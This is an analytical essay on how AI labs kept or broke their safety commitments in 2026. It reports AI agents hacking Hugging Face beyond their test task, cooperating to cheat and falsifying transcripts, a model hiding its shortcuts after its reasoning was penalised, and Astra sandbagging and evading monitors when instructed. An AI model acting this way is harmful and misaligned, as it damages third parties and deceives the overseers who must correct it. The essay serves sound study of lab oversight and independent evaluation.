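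Most of the agents already had the answer they were looking for. Some had read online that the test also checked how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find more evidence. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra attacks didn't improve their scores. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI (2026)).

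Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), said the models had pursued the goal they were given in an unexpected way, and he saw no sign that they were secretly pursuing another. He also wanted outsiders to see more of what happens inside labs before something goes wrong.

OpenAI's most specific promises covered models that it released or rated Critical, and the model that did most of the damage was neither. Staff had reduced its safeguards to find out how well it could hack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as High. OpenAI could have a serious accident without clearly breaking its framework, because the strictest promises applied only after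 OpenAI itself had rated a model Critical, the highest level.

OpenAI already had software that scanned models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times reported that executives had rejected two employees' warnings about monitoring, which, if true, would help explain why the software wasn't running.

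The team that noticed the agents in late May did what a good safety culture requires by spotting the problem, whether or not it was a safety team. But more than six weeks passed before the break-in, and the people in charge in July still didn't understand the danger. OpenAI admits that it handled early warnings badly. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone knew these things in May.

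### The August halt and the release of Astra

OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time as staff made them safer. Soon afterwards, on 7 August, it separately announced that tests and expert assessments of Astra, its next major model, meant it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

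A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
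| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. During the pause, OpenAI secured its research systems, tried to break into them, and began monitoring more of its models' work. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

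These measures were expensive, although OpenAI hasn't published a total. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the slowdown one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, considered the pause a positive sign. It also warned that competition might stop labs from taking enough time.

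It isn't clear who made these decisions. Altman announced the training pause and wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president, posted the same news (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company hasn't said what the Safety Advisory Group advised, or whether anyone in the safety teams had asked for a longer pause. The staff who tested Astra did, however, produce the finding that triggered the stricter rules.

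When OpenAI released Astra, it let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access later to people defending computer systems. The company also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitored Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools (OpenAI).

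OpenAI staff encrypted saved copies of GPT-6 Astra. New versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely as coding agents, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

One of the alignment tests imitated the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack nearby systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that seeing no failures in a test doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

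OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that Astra was better aligned overall and that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient.

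OpenAI's framework committed the company to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) noted that the framework required the company to slow down. OpenAI did so before it was certain that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But work on Astra never stopped completely, and OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of the model four days before it confirmed the rating.

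The more serious weakness is that OpenAI hadn't said beforehand what safeguards a Critical model would need. It worked them out in the same few weeks it was trying to release one, then judged for itself that they were good enough. The promise held in the sense that it changed what OpenAI did, but nobody outside the company could say in advance what keeping it would involve.

### Google finds a penalty on a model's reasoning

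Researchers at several labs had warned that punishing a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide that reasoning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says, "we avoid training directly against our monitors". This describes what Google does and is not a formal commitment, so Google could change the practice without breaking a rule.

Models often learn to take shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job. Developers are understandably tempted to punish a model for writing about these shortcuts. The model will soon write about them less, and the developer may believe the problem is solved.

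In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. According to figures Cheng quotes from the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

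Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the silence. Google describes the affected run as small and says it wasn't part of any model it released, so the mistake probably did little direct harm. It may also have been useful, since other labs can now cite a real example when arguing against penalising reasoning deliberately.

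Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google, co-wrote the disclosure, even though the result was awkward. Google hasn't said who discovered the penalty, how long it went unnoticed, or whether anyone had the authority to stop the run.

Models may also evade monitoring deliberately. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally control their written reasoning better than OpenAI's do, and that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this when it was released because a test for it didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often get past reasoning monitors when it has a motive, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

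### Which promises held

| Case | Could outsiders check the promise? | Safety staff's known authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Hardly, because it had no schedule or published accounts | Could request computing power | Apparently broken |
| Testing GPT-4o | Partly, because tests were required but no minimum time | Ran tests and advised | Kept, but in a rush |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Yes, though the deadline was disputed | Unknown | Kept late |
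| Anthropic's promise to stop | Partly, because Anthropic judged its own models | Advised on the policy | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI's rules for Critical models | Partly, because the safeguards weren't specified in advance | Tested and advised | Mostly kept |
| Google's practice on reasoning | No, because training is private | Unknown | Broken by accident, then disclosed |

OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was the least effective of these commitments. Although the figure sounds exact, OpenAI never said how much compute it would deliver by what date, so Leike couldn't show that it had missed a target. The rules for Critical models worked better, probably because they tied a test result to an action the company had already agreed to take. Staff who found that Astra might be Critical didn't have to persuade executives that hacking was dangerous, because the company had settled that years before.

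Specific promises also have a weakness. Breaking Anthropic's clear promise to stop would have been embarrassing, so the company had a reason to rewrite it first. A vague promise can stay in place for years because nobody can show that the company has broken it. Mowshowitz sees labs moving towards vaguer commitments, since they increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks the three leading labs' decisions have been reasonable so far, but that this approach fails badly if the people in charge only want to look safe.

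We can't learn much from these cases about whether formal authority helps, because we know of no safety employees in them who could force the company to wait. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff tested and advised, while executives or directors decided. We don't know how this worked at Google. To learn whether a veto matters, we would need to compare these cases with some in which safety staff had one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members are directors, and the company hasn't said whether the committee asked for any of the delays to Astra.

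### Why six cases can't prove what caused them

Even the August halt, the most encouraging case, has too many possible causes to show what difference the safety staff made. OpenAI had a written rule, staff who tested for danger, and executives who said they took the result seriously. But it had also just attacked another company by accident, and AI executives were publicly demanding details (Fortune (2026)). A stock market listing was approaching, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had just signed a statement about pacing. Without these other pressures, OpenAI might have responded differently to the same test result.

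The known cases are also an unusual sample, because they became public through leaks, resignations, obviously missing reports or company announcements. Suppose that safety staff at one lab object to 20 launches over several years. Managers agree to delay 15 and ignore the other five objections, two of which leak. Outsiders see only two failures, although managers accepted three quarters of the objections. At another lab, managers ignore 19 of 20 objections and advertise the one they accepted. If nothing leaks, this lab looks better than the first.

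Some successes leave no record even inside the company. A product manager who expects the safety team to object may never propose a risky launch. An engineer may fix a dangerous flaw after a short conversation with a colleague, without either of them writing it down.

A company that does record a success can keep it private. On 20 July 2026, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had paused employees' access to a model built for very long tasks. The model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). The public knows about the pause only because OpenAI wrote about it. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested became public when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit.

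## What outside raters and evaluators have found

Labs seldom let outsiders read the internal records that would show how often safety staff have changed a decision, so most raters grade the documents that companies publish. In 2026 a few evaluators worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but each had to agree on terms with the company it was evaluating.

### Scores for written rules

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, the researchers quoted the framework's commitments, gave a percentage score and explained the score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve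 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance score, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The researchers scored all six from the text of the frameworks, so a lab's score for culture depends on what its framework says about it.

This method can miss relevant posts. A related governance criterion is whether the lab has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning something similar. The other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, apparently got nothing, although OpenAI had a head of safety at the time.

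High scores can mislead in the same way. If two labs promised to appoint a risk officer who reports to the board, they would get the same score even if one officer sent back three launches a year and the other approved everything. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was.

A score can also go out of date quickly. The study treats a commitment to pause as part of a good framework, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training about two months after the study came out.

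The study is more useful for showing what the frameworks leave out. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

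### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent a questionnaire, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two other companies completed.

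These are the overall grades and those in the five categories most relevant to catastrophic risk, from the summary by the Future of Life Institute:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
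| Overall | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic is furthest ahead in governance. Google DeepMind's C- in that category is unsurprising, given how little Google publishes about who can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did worst on existential safety, the weakest category across the industry. OpenAI's overall grade was down from a C+ the previous winter.

An earlier edition of the index criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral for not publishing their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. The appeal also cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three quarters of the people the agency paid for reporting financial misconduct had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. If lab employees behave similarly, most will go to a manager or an internal hotline before a regulator,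 and outsiders can't judge a hotline whose rules are secret. OpenAI had published its policy by the time of the appeal but still got only a C for governance in July.

In early July, the Future of Life Institute also put OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal service since May, but the reviewers couldn't have known because OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. Within days of the ranking, the agents attacked Hugging Face.

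### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' methods and findings.

The evaluators originally had two days on site, at the end of July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back. In their second, they pointed out gaps in the records, and OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set. They spent six days there in total. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing agents' actions and unedited reasoning. This was too much to read in the time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often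 unreliable.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had organised joint projects to cheat on their test, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications by the agents.

The inquiry revealed much less about the company, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. The investigators therefore couldn't say why early warnings had achieved so little, or whether executives had overruled staff who wanted better monitoring. Their comments on OpenAI's conduct were mostly favourable. They wrote that it had been very forthcoming and had set an "excellent precedent" by bringing in outsiders early.

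OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. They said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The outside evaluators' 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more than they had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposals, which include searching a model's training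 data for similar incidents and testing how the model behaves when developers leave out parts of that data.

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### METR contradicts Anthropic's public report

METR studied Anthropic for longer, spending about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, analysing internal data and interviewing employees about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks had about doubled from a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of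 acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review while Anthropic was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. METR would probably have softened its findings if it had only wanted to please the company.

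However, the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Some of Anthropic's safety leaders may therefore have believed much of what METR reported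 before METR made it public.

### The terms for embedded assessors

METR's study of Anthropic began before the company introduced embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, posted on 15 October 2026, that it had started giving a METR team this access. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

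Only METR has this much access. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had promised in September that assessors would have employee-like access, but the agreements give each organisation a particular task and access to match:

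| Assessor | Task | Who publishes | What the lab can hold back | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR, without prior approval | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | METR takes no fee |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR | Confidential information | METR takes no fee |
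| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, and staff's statements that nobody has confirmed | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing |
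| Goodfire at OpenAI | Looking inside models to find and fix problems | Goodfire, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Unclear |

METR relies on donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could therefore withstand the loss of a lab's goodwill financially, though it would still lose its access to that lab. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

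METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI's redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo's terms also prevent OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's terms include "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Computer security researchers often agree to such delays because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning. At Anthropic, METR has the right to publish subject only to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to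 its models*.

Apollo's rule about conversations could matter more than redactions or delays. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a manager ended a safety test early. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects the company from false rumours, but it makes it hard to publish anything that staff know but nobody wrote down.

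OpenAI also approves in advance which of its employees Apollo can talk to. If someone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers talking to employees important because they tell evaluators what they are missing.

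OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had watched assessors bargain for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised much more. He wrote that he asked colleagues why and nobody had a good answer.

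Google has also agreed to independent evaluation under the White House accord of September 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced embedded assessors at DeepMind.

### Can outsiders do the work of safety staff?

Embedded assessors stay too briefly and study too little to replace a lab's own safety staff. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's assessment four months. Lab staff still have to notice strange log entries, as an internal team at OpenAI did in May, and repair safeguards after the assessors leave. Assessors also rely on staff to gather data and explain it, so a lab that cut its safety teams because it had assessors would soon get worse assessments too.

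Outside assessors can strengthen the position of safety-focused staff. An assessor with the right to publish can report problems that employees often can't safely disclose, because the assessor has no job at the lab to lose. Managers may also take an internal objection more seriously if they expect METR to read the records of a decision, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This second source of information should make it harder for executives to keep bad news from the board.

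None of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly about whether the company follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's primary job. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release models. If it goes ahead, it could provide some of the best evidence yet on whether executives listen to safety staff.

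### Access that a lab can withdraw

METR and the other assessors are inside the labs because the labs agreed to have them. Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors have legal authority, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff, chooses whom they can interview and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support most of these points. Transluce, for example, can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's main protection is that it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

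An assessor can also soften its own report without any pressure from the lab. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and their admission makes them easier to trust, but an investigator who didn't need an invitation wouldn't have had to weigh these concerns.

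The labs have reasonable arguments for controlling access. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Companies also fear that assessors might carry their methods to competitors. Even careful assessors can be attacked. METR disclosed that thieves had stolen a key giving access to public models earlier in 2026, and that someone later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. These risks justify background checks, company laptops and some redactions, but they are a weaker reason for labs to choose which employees an assessor can interview, especially when the assessor already works in the building under a confidentiality agreement.

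A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face inquiry, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that if labs wouldn't agree to this, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

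California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but the state can seek internal messages and sworn testimony about that culture without first agreeing with the company on the scope of its inquiry.
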